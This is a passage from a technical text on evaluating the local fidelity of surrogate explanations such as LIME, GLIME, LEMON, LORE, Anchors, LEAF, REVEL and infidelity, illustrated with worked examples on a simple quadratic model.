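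The default settings give plenty of effective samples, but the samples are hardly local. Copies of the image are missing 10 regions on average before weighting, and the kernel lowers this only to 9.2. A default R² for an image therefore measures how well g predicts f on pictures with nearly half their content replaced. With Euclidean distance, a small kernel width makes the score local but leaves no data to compute it from, while a large width keeps plenty of data but makes the score no longer local.

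Tan and colleagues had set the distance to Euclidean by hand, following the advice in the original LIME paper. *LIME and Neighborhood* also reports that Ribeiro and colleagues recommended Euclidean distance for images and cosine distance for text. But a kernel width of 0.25 suits a distance that runs from 0 to 1. With 20 regions, Euclidean distance runs from 0 to about 4.5, and removing a single region puts a copy at a distance of 1, or four kernel widths.

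Other packages combine different distances and default kernel widths. Xplique, an explanation library from the research project DEEL, uses Euclidean distance with a default width of 45, and its documentation warns that all similarities will be close to 0 if the user doesn't adapt the width to the input size. *Source code for lime_image*, from the explanation library DIANNA, wraps LIME and sets a default width of 25 for images. With cosine distance, this width gives every sample a weight above 0.999, so the kernel has practically no effect. A kernel width reported with a score therefore means little without the distance and the exact kernel formula.

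### GLIME's experiments

Tan and colleagues used 100 ImageNet photographs, each from a different class, to test the effect of small weights. The black-box models were the convolutional network ResNet18 and a small Swin transformer. With 2,048 samples per explanation, LIME's R² was close to zero at widths of 0.25 and 0.5 for both models.

The ridge regression's penalty causes this. At these widths the altered copies have a tiny total weight, so fitting them barely reduces the loss, while any nonzero coefficient adds to the penalty. The regression therefore sets nearly all coefficients to about zero, which makes the surrogate a constant, and the best constant has an R² of 0. Removing the penalty made LIME a little more stable but didn't solve the problem, because there were still too few effective samples to determine the coefficients. Removing the weights helped more.

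The explanations also varied from run to run. Tan and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of regions that two top-20 lists share divided by the number that appear in either. For LIME at a width of 0.25, the index was only about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. GLIME-Binomial and GLIME-Gauss, which adds normal noise to the input, gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. The coefficients from LIME and GLIME-Binomial became more alike as the number of samples grew, as the identity predicts, but at small widths they would have needed an impractical number of samples to match.

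*GLIME* also derives a number of samples that is enough to guarantee a given accuracy. This number grows with 2⁸ᵈ for LIME, where d is the number of regions, but has no such factor for GLIME-Binomial. Either method may need fewer samples than this, so the ratio of the two numbers doesn't measure the actual speed-up.

High stability at the smallest width is weak evidence for GLIME-Binomial. At a width of 0.25, it removes each region with a probability of about one in nine million. For an image with 20 regions, only about one sample in 440,000 would differ from the original. A regression on identical images gives the same coefficients for every seed, but they contain no information about the individual regions. This would explain why the reported Jaccard index with 1,024 samples was 0.998 at a width of 0.25 but only 0.772 at 0.5 and 0.661 at 5. Drawing directly from the equivalent distribution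 fixes the effective sample size, but it doesn't help when the kernel is so narrow that it excludes almost every altered image.

GLIME-Gauss avoids this limit because it adds noise, which can be arbitrarily small, whereas LIME has to remove at least one whole region. On ImageNet, the distance from the original image to LIME's samples was about 0.7 times the length of the image vector, as expected if half the content is removed (√0.5 ≈ 0.71). GLIME-Gauss's noisy copies were much closer to the original.

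The fidelity comparison is less convincing than the stability comparison because Tan and colleagues scored LIME and GLIME differently. For LIME, they used the R² that the package returns, computed on its own weighted samples. For GLIME, they drew points from a ball around the input and calculated the much more generous 1/(1 + MSE). They also plotted R² for both methods and found it consistently higher for GLIME, but each explanation had its own sampling distribution there too. These results show that LIME's surrogate had collapsed to a constant at small widths, but not how much better GLIME's would be on a common set of points.

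The ball-based scores do allow comparisons among GLIME's own variants. Fidelity tended to peak at a radius larger than the standard deviation of the noise used for the fit. This is at least partly because noise with standard deviation σ on each of d coordinates typically lands at a distance of about σ√d, which is 4.5σ for 20 coordinates. A surrogate meant to be faithful within a radius r therefore needs noise with a standard deviation of roughly r/√d rather than r. Laplace noise, which has heavier tails than normal noise, usually gave the best fidelity, though normal noise was sometimes better at large radii.

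In a study with 10 participants per task, people rated GLIME's explanations higher than LIME's. For correct predictions, participants rated how well an explanation matched their intuition, which is a test of plausibility, and GLIME scored 3.37 out of 5 to LIME's 2.96. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much an explanation helped to reveal the reasons for the mistake, and GLIME scored 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. Neither task compared g's outputs with f's.

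### Smaller changes instead of smaller weights

Gaudel and colleagues found the same collapse in tabular data. They explained a random forest on the Wine dataset with LIME's binning switched off. When they reduced the kernel width σ to 0.1, almost all the weight was on the explained row and every coefficient became zero. Their remedy, s-LIME, draws equally weighted points whose distance from the input is comparable to σ.

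For tables, s-LIME adds normal noise to the row. For images and time series, it fades each region partway towards a baseline instead of removing it. For each region, it draws a weight α between 1 − σ and 1, then adds α times the original to 1 − α times the baseline, which was black in the image experiments. With σ = 0.1, every region keeps at least 90% of its original content. As σ shrinks, the coefficients approach the gradient of f with respect to these weights, provided f is smooth. The method doesn't work for text, because a word can only be kept or removed, not faded.

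For each method, Gaudel and colleagues chose the width with the highest average R². For AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 images, s-LIME reached 0.84 and LIME 0.55. For a residual network on StarlightCurves, a time-series dataset, s-LIME reached 0.87 and LIME 0.44. s-LIME brought little or no gain for random forests and decision trees, whose predictions are constant between thresholds. On the Compas dataset, both methods scored 0.30 for a random forest.

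Part of the gain in R² must come from the test itself, since a smooth function is easier to fit in a smaller neighbourhood. But Gaudel and colleagues also checked the explanations against models whose important features they knew, and this check doesn't depend on evaluation points. For a logistic regression on Compas, s-LIME recovered all the important features and LIME recovered 52% of them. On Diabetes, the figures were 100% and 88%. These results are better evidence than the gain in R² that sampling nearby improved the explanations.

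### Drawing points from a ball

For tabular data, Collaris and colleagues introduced a way to draw points from a ball around the input x with any chosen kernel. Their method draws one standard normal value per feature and divides the resulting vector by its length, which gives a direction, with all directions equally likely. It then draws a radius r and moves that far from x in that direction.

A ball has much more volume near its surface than near its centre, so drawing each sample's distance r from x uniformly would crowd the points around x. To fill a ball of radius R evenly in d dimensions, one sets r = R·U^(1/d), where U is uniform between 0 and 1. In an evenly filled ball, only 1 point in 2ᵈ lies within half the radius. With the 13 features of the Wine dataset, that is 1 in 8,192, so a score on such a ball mainly measures fidelity in the outer shell.

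With a kernel K and d features, the density of the radius r is proportional to K(r)·rᵈ⁻¹. The sampler integrates this density numerically to get the share of points within each radius, then draws a random share and looks up the matching radius. A Gaussian kernel never reaches zero, so the package by Collaris and colleagues, *lemon explainer*, cuts it off at the radius that contains 99.9% of the points, which is 5.9 kernel widths for 13 features.

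Shrestha and colleagues used this sampler both to fit their surrogate and to draw the 50,000 evaluation points for each RMSE. Their surrogate is a piecewise linear spline whose bend points are set during fitting. LEMON uses the sampler with a linear surrogate, so comparing it with LIME and the spline method partly separates the effect of sampling from that of flexibility. On average, LEMON had 47% less error than LIME, and the spline method had 32% less error than LEMON. For the random forest on Wine at a width of 0.1, the RMSE was 0.041 with LIME, 0.018 with LEMON and 0.005 with splines. But for a neural network on the breast cancer data at LIME's default width, the spline method's RMSE was 0.287, higher than LEMON's 0.228.

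The 47% probably overstates the benefit of better sampling, because the evaluation used the same distribution that LEMON used for fitting. Ball sampling also differs slightly from an unweighted version of LIME. By the identity, LIME's weighted fit is equivalent to an unweighted fit on samples from the kernel multiplied by P, the distribution of its original samples, whereas the ball sampler uses the kernel alone. The two distributions are nearly the same if the kernel is much narrower than P. As the kernel widens, LIME's distribution approaches P and stops widening, while the ball keeps expanding.

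On Wine at the default width of 2.7, a typical evaluation point is nearly 10 units from the explained row. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, two random rows of the data are only about 5 units apart. LIME's large errors at this width therefore come from points well outside the data it sampled. A surrogate fitted to such distant points can also have a very low error. On the breast cancer data, LEMON's RMSE for a naive Bayes classifier fell from 0.263 at a width of 1 to 0.001 at the default width, probably because the classifier gives almost the same probability everywhere at that distance. The results at widths of 0.1 and 0.3 are more relevant to local fidelity, and LEMON had lower errors than LIME at those widths too.

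### How many points to draw

The running example shows roughly how precise a score is. When noise of the same size generates both the fitting and the evaluation points, the squared gap between f and g has a mean of 2s⁴ and a standard deviation of 7.5s⁴. With n equally weighted points, the estimated mean squared error therefore typically has a relative error of about 3.7/√n, which is 37% for 100 points, 12% for 1,000 and 1.7% for 50,000. The relative error of the RMSE is about half that. With weighted points, n_eff roughly replaces n, so 5,000 points with an effective sample size of 14 give an estimate of the mean squared error that may be off by 100%.

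For a model that is quick to run, the following procedure costs little:

1. Fit the surrogate and leave it unchanged. Then draw new points from the evaluation distribution, directly and with equal weights if possible.
2. If the points need weights, calculate the effective sample size without the original input and report it next to the score. If it is below a few hundred, change the sampler so that it draws closer points. Adding more distant points rarely helps, because n_eff grows only in proportion to n. At a Euclidean width of 0.5 and with 20 regions, an effective sample size of 100 would take about 50 million copies.
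3. Score the same surrogate on about ten sets of points, each with a new random seed. If the scores vary by more than the difference that matters to the user, double the number of points and repeat.
4. Refit the surrogate with new seeds and score each version on the same large set of points. The variation that remains comes from the fit, and more evaluation points won't reduce it.

Stabilized-LIME, an unrelated method also known as S-LIME, uses a hypothesis test to determine how many samples a stable explanation needs. Tan and colleagues note that this substantially increases computation time.

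A score can be stable and still be wrong about the neighbourhood of interest. *Is this the Right Neighborhood?* makes the same point about explanations, which can be stable without representing the model's behaviour around the input. For example, with Euclidean distance and a width of 0.25, LIME returns an R² near zero across seeds, and only the effective sample size of 1 shows that the score rests on a single image.

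## Agreement on the predicted class

R² and the average errors measure how closely g reproduces f's numerical output. Many people affected by a classifier see only its decision, such as whether a bank approved their loan. For someone who acts on the decision alone, a gap between f and g matters only if it changes the class. Class agreement also suits surrogates that give no probability, such as if-then rules, and it is the only option when f returns only a label. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, lists accuracy and F1 among the standard measures of how well a surrogate mimics a black-box model.

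### Accuracy, F1 and AUC

Accuracy is the share of evaluation points to which f and g assign the same class, with f's class used in place of the true label.

F1 requires calling one of the two classes positive. Let TP be the number of points that both models put in the positive class, FP the number that only g puts there, and FN the number that only f puts there. Then

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

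F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, TP/(TP + FP), and recall, TP/(TP + FN). The formula leaves out points that both models classify as negative, so F1 depends on which class is treated as positive, as *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence* points out. Suppose f puts 95 of 100 points in class A and 5 in class B, and the surrogate predicts A for every point. Its accuracy is 0.95, but its F1 is 0.97 if A is the positive class and 0 if B is.

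AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses g's numerical output but only f's class. If we pick one point at random from each of f's two classes, AUC is the probability that g gives the higher output to the point f classifies as positive, with ties counting as half. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a constant surrogate scores 0.5. Like rank correlation, AUC doesn't change if we add a constant to g, so it can't show whether g puts the class boundary in the right place.

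Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, warn that accuracy and F1 can greatly overstate performance when one class is much larger than the other. They recommend the MCC, which is the ordinary correlation between the two models' answers, coded as ones and zeros. It is high only if g does well on both of f's classes and both of g's answers are reliable. A simpler remedy is to report agreement separately for each of f's classes. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) does this with true-positive and true-negative rates. The surrogate that always answers A would have rates of 1 and 0, which makes its failure obvious.

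### A class boundary in the running example

Let f(x) = x² assign the class "high" when its output is at least 2.25 and "low" otherwise. Every x between −1.5 and 1.5 is then low, including the input x = 1. With the same threshold, the wide surrogate, 2x, switches to high at x = 1.125, and the narrow one, 2x − 0.99, switches at x = 1.62. The wide surrogate therefore disagrees with f between 1.125 and 1.5, and the narrow one between 1.5 and 1.62. Both also disagree with f below −1.5, where f is high and the surrogates are low.

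The table gives the accuracy on points spread evenly within a radius of x = 1. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that always predicts "low".

| Radius | Share of points that f calls high | Wide surrogate | Narrow surrogate | Always "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 62.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 25% | 81.3% | 94.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 90.6% | 97.0% | 62.5% |
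| 3 | 50% | 85.4% | 89.7% | 50.0% |

Far from a class boundary, class agreement can't be used to distinguish a good surrogate from a useless one. Within 0.1 of the input, the wide surrogate's output is about 1 too high at every point, yet its class agreement is perfect. The outputs of f there range from 0.81 to 1.21, so any surrogate that stays below 2.25 has perfect class agreement, even if its slope is wrong or zero.

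The wide surrogate's score also goes up and down as the radius grows. It first falls from 100% to 62.5% as the neighbourhood takes in the stretch from 1.125 to 1.5, where the two models disagree. As the radius grows from 0.5 to 2.5, it adds only points on which they agree, and the score rises to 92.5%. Beyond that, the neighbourhood takes in part of the curve's left arm, where the models disagree again, and the score falls towards 50%. A high score at one radius therefore doesn't imply an equally high score at a smaller or larger one.

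Class agreement can also rank surrogates differently than average error does. Within a radius of 2, the wide surrogate has the lower RMSE, 1.24 against 1.78, but the narrow surrogate has the higher accuracy because its boundary is closer to f's. Which surrogate a user would prefer at this radius therefore depends on whether they want to know f's output or its class.

F1 depends on which class is treated as positive. Within 0.5 of the input, where f predicts "low" everywhere, the wide surrogate's F1 is 0 if "high" is the positive class and 0.77 if "low" is. AUC is undefined there because it needs points from both classes. Within a radius of 2, AUC is exactly 1 for both surrogates, since every high point lies to the right of every low one and both surrogates' lines slope upward. AUC therefore does not reflect the 0.375 error in the wide surrogate's boundary.

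### Neighbourhoods with only one class

On real data, a small neighbourhood often lies entirely within one class, so AUC can't be computed there. Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2018) had this problem in *LEAFAGE* when they wanted to score surrogates by AUC inside a sphere of fixed radius, as Laugel and colleagues do. They expanded each sphere until it included test rows from the opposite class. This makes AUC computable for every input, but the spheres are larger for inputs deep inside their class than for inputs near a boundary, so the average over inputs mixes very different degrees of locality.

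Adhikari and colleagues compared LIME with their own method, LEAFAGE, which fits a linear surrogate to training rows near the closest boundary. For three kinds of linear classifier, LIME's average AUC was at least 99.5% on every dataset. A high score is easy to get here because a linear surrogate can reproduce a linear classifier's ordering everywhere. For a nearest-neighbour classifier on one of the Wine tasks, LIME averaged 62.8% and LEAFAGE 62.9%, with standard deviations of about 37 points across inputs. An average that low with a spread that wide means that many surrogates ordered the points no better than chance.

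Another way to get points from both classes is to generate them. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) introduces LORE, which runs a genetic algorithm twice, once to generate points near the input with the same class and once to generate nearby points with a different class. It fits a small decision tree to the combined set and turns the branch that contains the input into a rule. Because the set is balanced, a surrogate can't score well by always predicting the majority class. But the set contains far more points from beyond the boundary than plain noise around the input would produce, so an F1 score measured on it isn't comparable with one measured on ordinary perturbations.

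LORE's evaluation measures agreement between the tree and f in three ways. "Fidelity" is the F1 between the tree and f on the points used to fit the tree. "l-fidelity" is the F1 on the points that the explanation's rule covers. "Hit" is 1 if the tree and f give the explained input the same class, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over three datasets and three types of classifier, fidelity was 0.993, l-fidelity 0.959 and hit 0.962. Although the tree matched f almost perfectly on the points used to fit it, it gave nearly 4% of the explained inputs a different class from f, so the rules for those inputs explain decisions that f did not make.

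The same experiments also compare LORE with a single tree fitted to the whole test set. On German credit data, fidelity was 0.988 for LORE and 0.571 for the single tree, but each was scored on its own points. The hit rates, which use the same inputs for both, were much closer, at 0.925 for LORE and 0.880 for the tree. LORE also had a higher hit rate than LIME for random forests (0.941 against 0.826 on the Compas data, for example), but LIME had the higher rate for a neural network on census data (0.998 against 0.918).

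Some methods fail to produce a rule for certain inputs, and the average F1 then depends on how one counts those inputs. *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023) assigns a missing explanation an F1 of 0. A method that scores 1 on 90% of inputs and produces no rule for the rest then has the same average as one that scores 0.9 on every input. Reporting the share of missing explanations separately is clearer.

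### The precision of an anchor

A rule can also serve as an explanation without any surrogate model behind it. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that, when met, almost guarantees the prediction. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a classifier labels positive, the anchor is the presence of the words "not" and "bad". To test it, they keep these two words and replace others at random with similar words of the same part of speech. The precision of a rule A is the share of such copies that keep the original class:

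prec(A) = E over z drawn from D(z | A) of [ 1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0 ]

D is the distribution of perturbations, and D(z | A) is the same distribution restricted to perturbations that satisfy the rule A. If we treat the rule as a surrogate that predicts f(x) where it applies and makes no prediction elsewhere, precision is its accuracy where it applies. Coverage is the probability that a perturbation drawn from D satisfies the rule.

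The method looks for the rule with the largest coverage among those whose precision is at least 0.95. Because it can only estimate precision from samples, it requires the rule to meet this threshold with high probability, set at 95% in the experiments. For a single rule tested on fresh copies, 59 copies that all keep the class are enough for that level of confidence, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just below 0.05. The search needs more copies because it compares many candidate rules and some copies change class. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default implementation for text looks for the shortest anchor instead, as short rules tend to cover more. *MAnchors* (2025), which speeds up the search by reusing earlier rules, keeps the original precision and coverage criteria.

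Precision means little without coverage, because a rule that fixes every feature of the input always has a precision of 1 but covers almost nothing. Near a class boundary, the search can return a rule almost this specific. In one of the paper's examples, a classifier gives a man a 57% probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor needs conditions on nine of the twelve features. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear LIME explanation may be more useful in such cases.

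Precision also depends on D. In the running example, the rule "x is below 1.5" has a precision of 0.99 under normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it would qualify as an anchor. On points spread evenly between −10 and 10, its precision is 0.26, because the rule also covers the left arm of the curve. With a standard deviation of 0.1, f almost never changes class, so even the empty rule, which applies to everything, qualifies. The agreement is trivial, as before, but the empty rule makes this easy to see.

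On held-out rows from three tabular datasets, anchors had an average precision of 93.4% to 99.7% and covered between 1.1% and 28.6% of the rows. A simulated user who applied each LIME explanation to every row had a precision of 65.7% to 81.0%. This comparison tests what happens when an explanation comes without a stated region and people apply it everywhere, but it doesn't test LIME's local fidelity, since most of those rows were far from the explained input.

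Ribeiro and colleagues also asked 26 students to predict a classifier's decisions, and to answer "I don't know" unless they were very confident. After one explanation on the census data, the students' predictions were right 100% of the time with an anchor and 68.3% with LIME. They attempted 43.1% of the cases with an anchor and 89.2% with LIME, so anchors seem to help mainly by letting people recognize when not to guess. After a second explanation, precision was 87.4% with anchors and 89.9% with LIME. On recidivism data, precision was level after one explanation, but after two it was 95.8% with anchors and 72.9% with LIME.

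### LEAF

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* (Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi, 2021) introduces LEAF, a Python framework that evaluates linear explanations of classifiers in several ways. One is local fidelity, which LEAF measures as the F1 score between the classes that f and g assign to points around the input. It generates these points by adding normal noise to the input, with the same spread as the training data, so the neighbourhood is about as wide as the dataset.

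LEAF's other scores concern the explanation as a user would see it, after dropping all but K features. It calls this limit conciseness. Local concordance measures agreement at the input alone:

max(0, 1 − |f(x) − g(x)|)

Reiteration similarity is the average Jaccard index between the feature lists from repeated runs. Prescriptivity measures how well the explanation works as advice on how to change the decision. It is computed at x′, the point on the surrogate's decision boundary (g = 0.5) nearest to the input. The score is 1 if the model f also equals 0.5 at x′ and 0 if f is certain of either class there.

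In the running example, whose boundary is at 2.25, this advice would be to raise x from 1 to 1.125 according to the wide surrogate and to 1.62 according to the narrow one. Only the second change is large enough for f to output "high". However, prescriptivity treats overshooting and undershooting alike, so advice that just fails to change the class can score as well as advice that just succeeds. The published formula for x′ also contains a mistake. It moves every feature by (0.5 − g(x))/wᵢ, where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient, but that is the right change only if one feature moves alone. If K features moved together, g would change by K times the intended amount. Reaching the nearest point requires moving each feature by (0.5 − g(x))·wᵢ/Σwⱼ².

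Amparore and colleagues illustrate the scores with a random forest that predicts from ten features, mainly personality traits, whether someone is a frequent user of caffeine. For one person, the forest gave a probability of 0.72. They explained this prediction 50 times with each method and kept four features.

| LEAF score | What it compares | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fidelity | Classes from f and g around the input | 0.762 | 0.375 |
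| Local concordance | Outputs of f and g at the input | 0.78 | 0.949 |
| Reiteration similarity | Feature lists from repeated runs | Below 1 | 1 |
| Prescriptivity | Outputs of f and g on g's class boundary | Lower | Higher |

LIME looks twice as faithful as SHAP by the first score and clearly worse by the second. SHAP's four largest contributions plus the average output added up to 0.67 instead of 0.72, which accounts for its concordance of about 0.95. LIME's output at the input was off by 0.22 on average. A downward error of that size would take the surrogate from 0.72 to 0.50, the class boundary.

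Amparore and colleagues warn that their fidelity score could favour LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate by minimising the error on this kind of neighbourhood. SHAP doesn't use such a neighbourhood. To score it, they had to turn each feature's share of the prediction into a slope by dividing it by the distance between the feature's value and a background value, such as the dataset average. If the feature's value is close to the background value, a small share can become a very steep slope, and g can then be badly wrong a short distance away. This may have contributed to SHAP's low score. Concordance is biased towards SHAP, because SHAP's shares for all ten features add up to the prediction by construction, so only dropping features can lower its score.

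They give two possible reasons for a low local fidelity. The surrogate may be a poor fit, or the neighbourhood may contain a boundary too curved for any linear surrogate to follow. The F1 score also depends on the balance of classes. If "frequent user" was the positive class and more than about 62% of the sampled points belonged to it, a surrogate that always predicted "frequent user" would have scored above LIME's 0.762. A share of about 23% would be enough to match SHAP's 0.375. An F1 score for a neighbourhood should therefore be reported with the share of points in each class.

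Across six types of classifier on the same data, both methods had poor local fidelity for the neural network and the support vector machine. Keeping more features barely improved it, but dropping fewer features raised SHAP's concordance. SHAP's perfect stability depended on the small number of features. On datasets with 15 to 279 features, where SHAP samples combinations of features instead of trying them all, its explanations also varied from run to run.

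### REVEL and absolute differences

Sevillano-García, Luengo-Martín and Herrera (2022), in *REVEL Framework to Measure Local Linear Explanations for Black-Box Models*, object to LEAF's use of F1 on two grounds. Most points near an input have the same class as the input, so the classes are imbalanced. And F1 treats an output of 0.49 from g and 0.51 from f as a complete disagreement, although g has reproduced f's uncertainty almost exactly. They replace F1 with an average of absolute differences:

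local fidelity = average over the neighbourhood of [ 1 − |f(z) − g(z)| / C ]

Here f(z) and g(z) are lists of probabilities, one for each class, and |·| measures the distance between two such lists. C is the largest possible distance, which is 2 if the distance is the sum of the absolute differences. The pair 0.49 and 0.51 then scores 0.98 instead of counting as an error. REVEL's local concordance applies the same formula only at the input. It reaches 0 only at the greatest possible disagreement, whereas LEAF's version gives 0 to every gap of 1 or more. This holds only if g outputs valid probabilities, which REVEL ensures by fitting the surrogate to logits and converting the result. A line fitted directly to probabilities could produce a negative score.

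REVEL also revises LEAF's other scores. Its robustness measure accounts for the size and sign of each coefficient, so unlike the Jaccard index, it penalises two runs that use the same feature in opposite directions.

Sevillano-García and colleagues tested the scores on image classifiers, dividing each picture into square patches and replacing some of them with grey. LIME's local fidelity rose with the number of patches. They attribute the rise to the neighbourhood, not to better explanations. Their sampler chooses how many patches to hide without regard to the total, so hiding two patches removes an eighth of a picture with 16 patches but only a thirty-second of one with 64. With more patches, the altered copies are therefore closer to the original, and f changes less on them. Prescriptivity, which does not use this neighbourhood, fell as the number of patches rose.

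An average of absolute differences doesn't show whether the surrogate predicts the same class as f. A surrogate that outputs 0.49 wherever f outputs 0.51 scores 0.98 but predicts a different class from f at every point. A surrogate that outputs 0.93 wherever f outputs 0.95 gets the same score and agrees with f on the class every time. Someone who wants to know whether a change to an application would get it approved could rely only on the second surrogate.

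The new score doesn't solve the problem of imbalance either. Suppose f outputs 0.95 on 95 points and 0.05 on the other 5, and g outputs 0.95 everywhere. The score is 0.955, even though g doesn't reproduce the only change in f's output. F1 with the smaller class as positive would be 0, and AUC would be 0.5. As with RMSE, one needs the score of the best constant surrogate for comparison.

*ExplainReduce* (2025), which condenses many local surrogates into a small set, uses a different distance between probabilities, the squared Hellinger distance. For two classes it is

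½ [ (√p − √q)² + (√(1 − p) − √(1 − q))² ]

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the same class. It gives more weight to gaps near 0 and 1. The gap between 0.49 and 0.51 counts as 0.0002, while an equally large gap between 0.001 and 0.021 counts as about 0.0065. This is sensible for rare events, where a rise from 0.1% to 2.1% is a large one, but it makes the distance even less sensitive to errors at a decision threshold of 0.5.

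Reporting both kinds of score requires no extra calls to f, because the same calls give both the probabilities and the classes. The classes should come from the threshold used for the real decision, which for a cautious lender might be 0.8 instead of 0.5. It also helps to count separately the disagreements where f's output is well away from the threshold, say by more than 0.1, because these are not borderline cases.

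## Infidelity, the error in predicted output changes

R², average errors and class agreement all require a surrogate that predicts an output or a class. But many explanations are only a list of attributions, one number per feature, with no intercept to turn them into a prediction. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) introduced infidelity, a score for such lists. It compares the change in output predicted from the attributions with the actual change when the input is perturbed. The taxonomy *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) includes infidelity among the standard metrics for attributions.

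### The definition

INFD(Φ, f, x) = E over I drawn from μ of [ (IᵀΦ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))² ]

Φ is the list of attributions. I is the perturbation, the list of amounts subtracted from the features, so the perturbed input is x − I. The user chooses μ, the distribution of perturbations, which has the same role as the evaluation distribution in other scores. The predicted drop in output is IᵀΦ, the sum of the amounts subtracted from each feature multiplied by that feature's attribution. The actual drop is f(x) − f(x − I).

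For example, suppose two features have attributions of 0.3 and 0.1, and a perturbation lowers the first feature by 1 and the second by 2. The predicted drop is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If f falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the actual drop is 0.3 and the squared error is 0.04. Infidelity is the average of these squared errors. A perfect explanation scores 0, and the score has no upper limit.

Ancona and colleagues had earlier measured the correlation between the predicted and actual drops in output when groups of features are set to zero. Yeh and colleagues replaced the correlation with a squared error and allowed any kind of perturbation. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) likewise describes infidelity as a variation on μ-Fidelity, a score based on correlation. Multiplying every attribution by ten changes infidelity but not a correlation.

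The coefficients of a linear surrogate g can serve as Φ. The predicted drop is then g(x) − g(x − I), and the intercept cancels out. Infidelity is therefore the mean squared error of g after shifting it by a constant to agree with f at the input. Unlike R² and the unshifted mean squared error, it ignores errors in the intercept. It is also in squared units of the output, whereas R² divides by the variance of f's outputs.

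### Infidelity in the running example

Let the black-box model again be f(x) = x², explained at x = 1, and let the perturbed input be 1 + su, where u is a standard normal variable. A surrogate with slope 2 predicts that the output will rise by 2su, but it rises by 2su + s²u². The squared error is s⁴u⁴, and since u⁴ has a mean of 3, the infidelity is 3s⁴.

The wide and narrow surrogates both have slope 2, so they have the same infidelity, which is 0.0003 for noise of 0.1 and 3 for noise of 1. The score of 0.0003 does not reflect the wide surrogate's error at the input, where it outputs 2 and f outputs 1. This error matters to someone who uses the surrogate's output rather than only its coefficient.

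A perturbation can be random noise, or it can move the input to a baseline, such as zero, that stands for the absence of the feature. Many attribution methods compare the input with such a baseline. If the only perturbation moves x from 1 to 0, the output drops by 1, so a slope of 1 predicts the drop exactly. A slope of 2 predicts a drop of 2 and has an infidelity of 1. More generally, for a baseline b, the best slope is 1 + b, and a slope of 2 has an infidelity of (1 − b)⁴.

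| Perturbation | Best slope | Infidelity of slope 2 | Infidelity of slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal noise, s = 0.1 | 2 | 0.0003 | 0.0103 |
| Normal noise, s = 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Move x to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Move x to −1 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Move x to 3 | 4 | 16 | 36 |

The best explanation therefore depends on the choice of perturbation, an instance of the no-free-lunch theorem that Han and colleagues prove for local explanations. With a baseline of −1, the best explanation is that x has no influence, because f equals 1 at both −1 and 1. This correctly describes how the output at 1 differs from the output at −1, but it is very misleading for someone who wants to know what a small increase in x would do.

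### The best explanation for a given perturbation

Yeh and colleagues derive a formula for the attributions with the lowest possible infidelity:

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I Iᵀ IG(I)]

IG(I) is the average gradient of f along the straight line from the perturbed input x − I to x, known in attribution methods as integrated gradients. With a single feature, Φ* is a weighted average of these average gradients, with each perturbation weighted by the square of its size. For example, the gradient of x² rises from 0 to 2 between 0 and 1 and averages 1, which is the best slope for a baseline of 0. With several features, the matrix I Iᵀ holds the products of every pair of changes, and its inverse separates the effects of features that tend to change together.

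The product of Iᵀ and IG(I) is the actual drop in output, so we can also write the formula without gradients:

Φ* = (E[I Iᵀ])⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Minimising infidelity is a least-squares regression of the drops in output on the perturbations, with no intercept, so it is closely related to LIME's fit. The main difference is that LIME's surrogate doesn't have to agree with f exactly at the input.

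The inverse exists only if the perturbations vary enough to separate the features. With only one perturbation, from the input to a fixed baseline, any attributions that predict the right total drop are optimal, however they divide it among the features. Attributions are also undetermined for pixels that already equal the baseline. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on black backgrounds, replacing a background pixel with black changes nothing, so any attribution for that pixel gives the same infidelity. Yeh and colleagues handle this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix or by using a pseudo-inverse.

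#### Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values

Several well-known explanations minimise infidelity for a particular kind of perturbation:

- The gradient is optimal in the limit for very small changes to one feature at a time.
- Occlusion is optimal when each perturbation sets one feature to zero. It records how far the output drops each time.
- Shapley values are optimal when the perturbations set random groups of features to zero, with each group of k out of d features weighted in proportion to 1/(C(d, k) · k · (d − k)), where C(d, k) is the number of such groups. The weight is infinite when k = d, which forces the attributions to add up to the total drop.

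Adding a second feature to the running example shows the difference. Let f be x₁² · x₂, explained at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The gradient is 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Setting either feature to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. The Shapley value averages a feature's effect over the possible orders of removal. The first feature removed causes a drop of 1 and the second causes no further drop, so each gets 0.5.

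| Explanation | Lower one feature by 0.1 | Set one feature to 0 | Set both features to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (2, 1) | 0.00005 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Occlusion (1, 1) | 0.004 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley values (0.5, 0.5) | 0.011 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each explanation has the lowest infidelity in one column. Each describes how f responds to a different kind of change, and none of them is mistaken.

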